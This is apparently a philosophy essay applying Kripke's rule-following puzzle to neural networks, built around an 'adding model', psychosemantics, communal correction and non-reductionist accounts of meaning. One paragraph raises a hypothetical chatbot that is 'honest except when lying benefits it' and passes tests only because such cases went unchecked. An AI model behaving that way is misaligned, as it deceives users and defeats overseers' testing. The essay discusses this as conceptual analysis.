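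The aim is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The log would therefore have to be limited to active or important attitudes.

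To get from weights to attitudes, an interpreter needs a theory of what gives internal states their content, which philosophers call *psychosemantics*. Chalmers sorts most of the proposals into two principles, and each already has a counterpart in the laboratory:

- *Information*: a state represents what it correlates with under suitable conditions. Researchers apply this when they train a probe to read some fact from a network's activity.
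- *Use*: a state represents what it leads the system to act on. Researchers apply this when they change the activity and watch what happens to the output.

In one experiment that Chalmers describes, Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the edit changed a belief and not just a phrase. But the change seems to work in only one direction, because the model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". An interpreter who looked only at the travel advice would therefore attribute too much to the model.

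Suppose a component of the adding model becomes active whenever a column produces a carry. By the information principle, it represents carrying. But on sums of up to 20 digits, its activity correlates equally well with "a carry in one of the first twenty columns". Changing the activity and observing the next digit doesn't distinguish the two readings either. Chalmers thinks that theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition. He thinks theories based on use suit those concepts better but often leave their content partly indeterminate. So an interpreter can use psychosemantics to work out which facts to look for, but still needs something like naturalness to choose between the readings that fit them.

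Chalmers uses *generalised* attitudes, which don't require a mind, so the adding model can have them even if it is too simple to have beliefs or goals. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70. In the same undemanding sense, the adding model can aim at giving the sum, if that is the best interpretation of it.

### Whose standard of naturalness

An interpreter who prefers natural meanings needs a measure of naturalness, and a network's categories may be unlike ours. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else to find out why people in some community are dying younger. It identifies a flock of migratory birds, some hospital patients and a recent high-pressure system as instances of the cause. Human languages may have no word or phrase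 for what these have in common.

Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt the claim, which Davidson's followers might make, that we can always find some translation. We might see that the system sorts things sensibly but have no matching category of our own. We may also be unable to start translating, because Davidson's method requires us to look for beliefs, desires and rational action, and the system may have none.

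If we insist on meanings that are natural by our standards, we will push such a system's outputs towards the nearest familiar category, perhaps a known disease, and lose what it found. But using the network's standards may give strange results in other cases. For example, the adding model might have learned a separate component for each of twenty columns. The rule about the last twenty digits would then have a short definition in terms of those components, while addition would need columns for which the network has no component. In our terms, addition is the simpler rule. Lewis would use physics as a standard that favours neither side, but it is doubtful whether physics gives us a way to rank these two functions.

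Someone who proposes an alien source of meaning has to explain why it is a source of *meaning*. Cappelen and Dever illustrate this with a pet rock. Alex says that the rock is telling us it's snowing, because for rocks a cluster of quartz crystals in the upper left means snow. Nobody should accept that. The same objection applies to the reply that a network's own standard of naturalness should count because anything a network does is natural by some standard.

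They suggest asking what contents are for. They describe an AI system that guides the world economy and whose outputs might be about sets of strategies for certain games. We could reasonably accept this odd interpretation if it made the best sense of how well the system does its job. By the same test, our standard is right for the adding model, because people use its outputs as answers to their sums, but wrong for the system that studies early deaths, whose job is to find things we have no words for. We could instead coin a word, "gloobish", for whatever that system is tracking. If "gloobish" just means "has the feature that makes the red light flash", we have learned very little. For the word to take on the system's own meaning, we would first have to know what gives the system's outputs their meaning.

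### Adding with errors, or adding and then guessing

Even with an agreed standard, two interpretations can tie. Suppose that the adding model gets every sum right when both numbers have at most 20 digits. For anything longer, it prints a string of digits that looks unrelated to the sum. Two accounts of it seem reasonable:

- **Error:** it follows addition and makes mistakes on long inputs.
- **Guessing:** it follows a rule for adding numbers of up to 20 digits and guesses after that. The rule doesn't cover longer sums, so the guesses are neither correct nor mistaken.

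Both accounts fit every line of the table, so running more sums won't distinguish them. The interpretive principle of charity favours the guessing account, which attributes fewer mistakes to the model, but the principle of naturalness favours the error account, because a rule that stops at 20 digits needs an extra condition.

Suppose an interpreter looks at 1,000 sums, 100 of them long. She takes off one point for every mistake an account attributes to the model and c points for an extra condition in the rule. The error account then scores −100 and the guessing account scores −c. If c is 50, she should say that the model guesses. If c is 200, she should say that it makes errors, and if c is 100, the accounts tie. With only 10 long sums in her sample, they would tie at c = 10. The model does not determine what c should be or which sample she should use. The number 20 also has to appear in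 both the guessing account's rule and the error account's explanation of the mistakes. Lewis's constraint applies to what signs mean, so it penalises only the guessing account. An interpreter who judged each account as a whole would see no difference.

Lewis's interpreter can look inside the network for a reason to choose between interpretations. If the components that carry digits keep working on long inputs but receive digits from the wrong columns, it is natural to say that the model is trying to add and failing. If those components become inactive and the output reflects only which digits are common, "guessing" is the better word. But the evidence could be mixed, with the components working normally in half the columns, and more than one circuit may describe what they do.

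The pattern of answers may not help either. Chalmers suggests that if a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, it probably has a false belief, but if its answer depends on the wording of the question, it may be in what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls a state of *in-between believing*. The adding model always gives the same answer to the same string, which looks like a false belief, but its answer may usually change when we swap the two numbers, which looks more like guessing.

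If the accounts really tie, an interpretationist says there is no fact about which is true. The facts are whatever the best interpretations have in common, which here is that the model adds numbers of up to 20 digits. This is constitutive underdetermination, but it is limited, because quus and ⊞ are still worse interpretations than either of the tied accounts.

Our two accounts disagree about whether a wrong answer to a 21-digit sum is a mistake by the model's own standard. Davidson compared such indeterminacy to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, but those scales record the same temperatures and never conflict. The indeterminacy here is still harmless, because on either account the user didn't get the sum they wanted, and engineers who want the model to handle longer sums have the same work to do.

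We should be more careful about calling a tie between accounts harmless when they predict different things. Suppose a chatbot's record fits both "it is honest but sometimes slips" and "it is honest except when lying benefits it". These accounts disagree about what the chatbot will do when a lie would benefit it greatly, so they may be tied only because nobody has tested the chatbot in enough such cases.

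### The interpreter's part

Critics often complain that interpretationism makes a system's rules depend on whoever is interpreting it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes chatbots as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", roughly the states we would attribute to them if we interpreted their behaviour well, whether or not these are real beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this leaves us with people projecting onto a black box. On this view, ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' remarks into questions, would have a quasi-desire to know more about its users. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a modern chatbot differ in kind, and that we must eventually say whether a model's belief is real.

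This is a strong objection to interpreting by behaviour alone. Lewis's interpreter could inspect ELIZA's program and find a short list of patterns for rearranging sentences, which explains ELIZA's questions better than any desire does.

The dependence on an interpreter may also lead to a regress. If I mean addition only because someone interprets me that way, we can ask why that person's thoughts are about addition. Interpretationists can answer that nobody has to do the interpreting. The best interpretation is the one that best satisfies the principles, and it can exist without anyone having found it, just as a chess position can have a best move that no player has found. The interpreter is then a dramatic device, like the God in Kripke's argument.

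That stops the regress, but now everything depends on where the principles come from. If they express our own sense of what is reasonable and regular, creatures with a different sense could interpret the same network by different principles and be just as right. If they come from the structure of the world, as Lewis thought, *Rule-Following and Intentionality* raises the opposite objection, that speakers have no say in what they mean. That is hard to accept about ourselves but less troubling for the adding model, since nobody supposed it had chosen its rule. Still, the structure of the world would also have to fix the value of c, and it is hard to see what in physics could do that.

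## Communal correction and irreducible meaning

Accounts based on dispositions, circuits, training histories or interpretations are supposed to explain what makes addition a model's rule without assuming any facts about meaning. Two responses to Kripke's sceptic give up looking for such an explanation. Kripke's sceptical solution does without a fact about meaning, whereas non-reductionists think there is such a fact but that it can't be explained in other terms.

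### When people may say that Jones means addition

Kripke's Wittgenstein explains a sentence by describing when people may assert it and what use it is to them to do so, rather than what would make it true. Miller (2020), in *What is the Sceptical Solution?*, applies this to "Jones means addition by '+'". People may say this if Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for simple sums, and his wrong answers are usually familiar slips, such as 28 for 19 + 19, and rarely bizarre, such as 5 for 68 + 57. Saying that Jones means addition rather than quaddition tells others that they can rely on his sums, which is useful to know if he is their grocer or, in Miller's example, if they are thinking of lending him money.

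Someone who has been alone since birth can go only by their own confidence. They would be justified in saying "125 is right" exactly when they could say "125 seems right to me", so there would be no difference between being right and seeming right. In a community, one member can feel sure of an answer that everyone else rejects. A whole community has nobody outside it to correct it either, but Wright (1984) stresses that, on Kripke's interpretation, the argument against the lone speaker doesn't extend to the community.

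Kripke distinguishes this from the theory that the right answer is whatever nearly everyone would give. He rejects that theory as a social version of dispositionalism, open to at least some of the same objections. For example, some numbers are too long for anyone in the community to add. The sceptical solution excludes quus only in the sense that we are not entitled to say that Jones means quus while he answers as we do. We may also say that he means addition even for numbers too long for anyone to add, but no further fact makes this true.

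Barry Stroud objected that mere agreement is too general. Jones agrees with us about both "+" and "×", so agreement alone does not explain why we may say that he means plus by "+" and not times. Miller repairs the account by comparing Jones's answers with those we give when we are disposed to say "'+' means addition". For 68 and 57 we answer 125, whereas we would answer 3,876 if we were disposed to say that "+" means multiplication. The repair also allows Jones to mean something different from the rest of us. For example, we may say that he means quaddition if he answers as we would if we were disposed to say "'+' means quaddition".

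### Who corrects a model

Suppose the adding model gets every sum right up to 20 digits and uses only the last 20 digits of longer numbers. It agrees with us about simple sums, but its answer of 1 to our 21-digit sum is bizarre. How often it gives bizarre answers depends on what people type. A shop that adds prices will never see one, and may say that the model means addition. A laboratory that adds 21-digit numbers will see them often, and under Miller's repair it may say that the model means "add the last 20 digits". This dependence on users was awkward for Warren's dispositionalism, because Warren was looking for a fact about the speaker. It is compatible with the sceptical solution, but then no further fact settles whether the shop or the laboratory is right.

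The solution requires a community whose members respond uniformly, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For a model, that community could be its engineers, the people who rated its answers, its users or everyone who does addition. These groups agree about short sums, so the choice of community rarely matters for addition. It matters more for a word such as "helpful", which raters and users may apply differently.

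Models might be able to form a community of their own. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that developed a system of signals without being given a rule for it, because a shared task rewarded them for coordinating. The paper argues that their signalling still has public criteria of correctness, since it is regular and has a role in a joint activity. Copies of the adding model couldn't check each other in this way, because they have the same weights and would all answer 1. Wittgenstein compared a similar check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports were true. Networks trained from different random seeds could at least disagree with each other.

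Feedback training looks more like ordinary correction, because people judge a model's answers and their judgements change its later ones. A user's complaint usually affects only the current conversation. If someone tells a chatbot that 68 + 57 isn't 5, the complaint becomes part of the text the chatbot is continuing, and the chatbot may retract its answer. Its weights stay the same, so the next user may get 5 again unless the provider adds the complaint to a later training record. The adding model can't take complaints as input.

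Under Kripke's conditions, it doesn't matter that a model's weights stay fixed. If a woman learned arithmetic and later lost the ability to form new memories, no correction would last, but as long as her sums mostly agreed with ours, we would still say that she means addition. If she began to answer 5 to every long sum, we would stop saying so. Users can withdraw their trust from a model in the same way, whether or not the model learns from it.

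According to Barman and colleagues, an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test faces only a benchmark, which is a fixed record of judgements about a fixed set of cases. Suppose an answer key contains the misprint "48+7=56". A pupil who loses a mark for writing 55 can object, and the teacher can recheck the answer, but a benchmark with the same misprint will keep marking 55 wrong until somebody edits it.

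This is a good point about benchmarks, but it applies less to models in use, because users can check answers that no benchmark covers. Barman and colleagues also take Kripke to hold that an extension is correct *because* it survives a community's correction. On Miller's reading that is too strong, since it turns survival into the kind of fact that Kripke says we can't have. Barman and colleagues rightly add that a practice of correction doesn't show what capacity produces the answers.

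Kripke's conditions also seem too permissive. A pocket calculator's answers agree with ours more reliably than most people's do, and people say that it adds, but they seldom say that it *means* addition by "+". Since Kripke's method is to look at what people actually say, this suggests that their practice includes some further condition on who or what can mean things.

### Being answerable for mistakes

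One candidate is responsibility. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, starts from the decision of *Nature* and other publishing bodies that ChatGPT can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for what it writes. Sambrotta argues that if this is so, it isn't a language user either:

1. The meaning of an expression is its role in inference, and rules give it that role.
2. So using a language requires following those rules. A disposition to make the right inferences isn't enough.
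3. An inner representation of the rules can't explain this, because applying it would require another rule.
4. Following rules therefore depends on a social practice in which people hold each other accountable.
5. We can hold something accountable only if it can learn from sanctions, and machines can't appreciate punishment or reward.

Sambrotta concludes that today's systems don't follow rules, though future ones might. The last step of the argument requires both that a rule-follower learn from correction and that the sanction matter to it. Feedback training may meet the first requirement, since it changes a model in response to its mistakes. The second is plausible for blame, but a pupil can stop forgetting to carry because a teacher points it out, without minding much either way. If the sanction does have to hurt, then whether a model follows the rule for addition depends on whether it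 can suffer, and it is hard to see what suffering has to do with the difference between plus and quus.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that following a rule requires a position in a practice rather than a feeling. Being committed to a claim means being in a position where others can challenge it and impose consequences if it fails. At present, only people enforce correctness and answer for the results, so on this view neither the adding model nor a chatbot follows a rule, however accurate its sums are. Fenoglio holds that no test of behaviour could show otherwise, and leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. If they could, a model might begin to follow a rule without any change to its weights, because people had started to treat it differently.

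In *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, Lyre (2019) treats social grounding as a matter of degree. Wittgenstein imagined a god creating an exact copy of part of England for two minutes, including a person who does just what an English mathematician does in the middle of a calculation. Lyre takes Wittgenstein's answer to be that this person isn't calculating, because there is no practice of mathematics around them. By the same standard, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, doesn't play Go. Translation programs have an indirect social grounding, because they learned from texts written by people who do share in a practice. Lyre expected that a system with this grounding that could also converse fluently could become a real member of the language community. Today's chatbots fit that description fairly well, but the adding model is closer to AlphaGo.

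### Whether the sceptical solution undermines itself

Boghossian, Hattiangadi and Miller have all argued that it is incoherent to deny that there are facts about meaning. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* sets out this argument against two versions of the denial.

An *error theorist* says that every statement like "Jones means addition" is false, but that making such statements is useful. J. L. Mackie similarly held that moral judgements are false but help people to cooperate. For meaning, the useful policy would be to say that Jones means addition only when his answers agree with ours. But that policy is itself a rule, and someone who thinks there are no facts about what accords with a rule can't claim that we are complying with this one.

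A *non-factualist* says that "Jones follows a rule" doesn't try to state a fact and does some other job. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, describes Kripke's version as treating "follows a rule" as an honorific that expresses approval of Jones as a member of the community. But sentences that don't state facts can also be used correctly or incorrectly. Suppose Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!" This might be correct if he plans to write a fugue, or it might be correct if he plans to write a fugue and it is before some future date, or plans to write a novel and it is after that date. Everything Glenn has done so far fits both conditions. The non-factualist needs a fact to decide between them, but has said that there are no such facts.

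The same trouble arises if we say that calling the adding model an adder just expresses our trust in its sums. Something would then have to determine that our trust covers all its sums, and not only those of up to 20 digits.

Allan Gibbard, who explains talk of meaning as an expression of plans, replies with a comparison to ethics. If goodness consists in pleasure, then it has a naturalistic explanation. But the claim that goodness consists in pleasure is still an ethical claim, and on a view like A. J. Ayer's it expresses approval of pleasure. Likewise, meaning might consist in some natural property even if saying so expresses a plan. This reply shows that Gibbard can accept an explanation of meaning, but it doesn't provide one. Somebody still has to name a natural property that excludes quus, and the sceptic argued that no candidate does.

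*Semantic Non-factualism in Kripke's Wittgenstein* (Boyd 2017) also defends the coherence of non-factualism. As Miller reports, Boyd distinguishes the claim "Jones associates this condition with this expression", which might state no fact, from the claim "this expression is warranted in this condition", which might state one. Miller objects that there would then be facts about what accords with a rule even though nobody could follow it.

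Miller thinks the sceptical solution can survive Stroud's objection but faces a worse problem. A non-factualist about morality can build a notion of moral truth from other standards, for instance by calling an attitude true if it would survive every improvement in our moral outlook, but a non-factualist about meaning has no standard to start from, because the sceptical argument has put them all in doubt. They have only people's dispositions to utter things, and deriving correctness from those looks to Miller like conjuring "something out of nothing".

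George Wilson avoids the objection by keeping facts about meaning. On his reading, the sceptic refutes only *classical realism*, his name for the idea that speakers first single out a property or function and then attach a word to it. He holds that what we mean by a word is settled over time. Kremer objects that this view turns into a form of subjectivism, and Miller objects that the sceptic can attack it in the same way as before. Wilson's view suggests that the adding model's 21-digit answers may not yet be correct or incorrect. Training has finished, but the way people go on to use and correct those answers may still settle what "+" means there.

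### Facts about meaning that nothing else explains

According to non-reductionists, Jones does mean addition, but we can't explain this without already describing him as meaning or understanding something. If he means addition, the ordinary sum is the right answer for any two numbers, which excludes every deviant rule, and nobody has to derive this from his finite dispositions. Colin McGinn objected that Kripke gave no argument for assuming that facts about meaning must reduce to other facts. A non-reductionist also needn't accept Hattiangadi's world of quadders. But an engineer can't tell from this view alone which systems have irreducible facts about meaning.

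#### McDowell

John McDowell thinks the sceptic falsely assumes that whatever is in someone's mind needs an interpretation before it can sort right answers from wrong ones. Each interpretation would then need another, as Kripke's instruction to count marbles depended on what "count" meant. McDowell concludes that understanding isn't a kind of interpreting. People who have grown up with addition understand "68 + 57" as asking for 125 without interpreting it first. Stroud holds a similar view, and *Rule-Following and Intentionality* objects to it that even if we drop the assumption, we can still ask what makes standards of correctness possible.

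A network has no inner interpreter either, but nor does a falling stone, so lacking one can't be enough to make the adding model a rule-follower. Miller, who develops McDowell's view, adds that people must be trained into a custom, and that we can't explain "training" and "custom" in this sense without talking about meaning. We therefore can't tell from a description of how an optimiser lowers the loss whether a chatbot has had the right sort of training, so whether it follows rules is left undecided. Miller also thinks that teaching people to add nearly always succeeds because of general facts about human nature. Networks are less uniform, as the 100 copies of BERT showed.

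#### Wright

Crispin Wright proposes that what people intend depends on their own best judgement about it, and that meaning works similarly. This would explain why we normally accept what people tell us they mean. The adding model makes no judgements about its own meaning, so it isn't a rule-follower on this account. A chatbot will say that it means addition, but this counts only if the sentence expresses a judgement. Wright treats judgement as basic, so his account doesn't settle whether the chatbot is a rule-follower.

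Wright has also argued that in the most basic cases, nothing really guides people when they follow a rule. On one account, following a rule means reasoning from the rule and the circumstances to an action, as in "stop if the light is red; the light is red; so stop". If calling something red worked like this, speakers would need the concept of red before they could learn the word, and Wittgenstein rejected that picture of language. Boghossian adds that such reasoning is itself rule-following, so it would need a further rule. Miller answers both by denying that applying a rule requires any extra inference. But if Wright is right, a model's lack of guidance doesn't distinguish it from people in the basic cases.

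#### Ginsborg

On Ginsborg's partly reductive view, to mean something by a word is to be disposed to use it in certain ways and to take those uses to be appropriate. The child who insists that 42 belongs after 40 takes this to be appropriate without knowing a rule. The adding model gives "55" a high probability after "48+7=", but that number only helps to select its output. Nothing in the model seems to amount to regarding 55 as appropriate, so it is not a rule-follower. A chatbot can defend its answer when challenged, and whether it follows a rule depends on whether it is then taking the answer to be appropriate or only producing the kind of text that people produce when they do. Critics reply that even in people, a pattern of uses that seem appropriate fits more than one meaning.

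#### Verheggen and Pettit

Verheggen thinks that non-reductionists can still discover what meaning requires. She builds on Davidson's idea of *triangulation*, in which two individuals respond to each other and to the same things in the world. A speaker's words have standards of correctness only if the speaker is aware of the possibility of being mistaken, and Verheggen argues that this awareness comes from such exchanges. The two individuals don't have to mean the same thing by the same words. For example, when Sheridan's Mrs Malaprop says "a nice derangement of epitaphs", her listeners can work out that she means a nice arrangement of epithets.

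The adding model doesn't respond to anyone's reactions or to things around it, so it fails this condition. Chatbots talk with people and sometimes disagree with them about the world, but it is unclear how far they share that world or whether they are aware that they could be wrong. A robot looking at the same table as its user would come closer, but even that wouldn't justify a positive verdict, because Verheggen presents the condition as necessary, not sufficient.

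Pettit describes how creatures could come to follow rules by interacting with each other. A pigeon can learn to peck at triangular doors, and we could build a simple robot to do the same. Pettit is willing to say that both believe a door is triangular, but neither follows a rule, because neither can think about triangularity itself and try to track it. Creatures that hunt together have to think about kinds of animal to agree on what to hunt. If they also teach each other, they can recognise that when two of them disagree about what belongs to a kind, at least one is wrong.

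The adding model resembles the pigeon, so Pettit wouldn't count it as a rule-follower. A chatbot can define addition and argue about whether 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, so it at least seems to treat addition as a topic. To be a rule-follower in Pettit's sense, it would also have to be trying to track sums when it calculates. Its ability to talk about addition doesn't establish this, since Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed its own way of adding.
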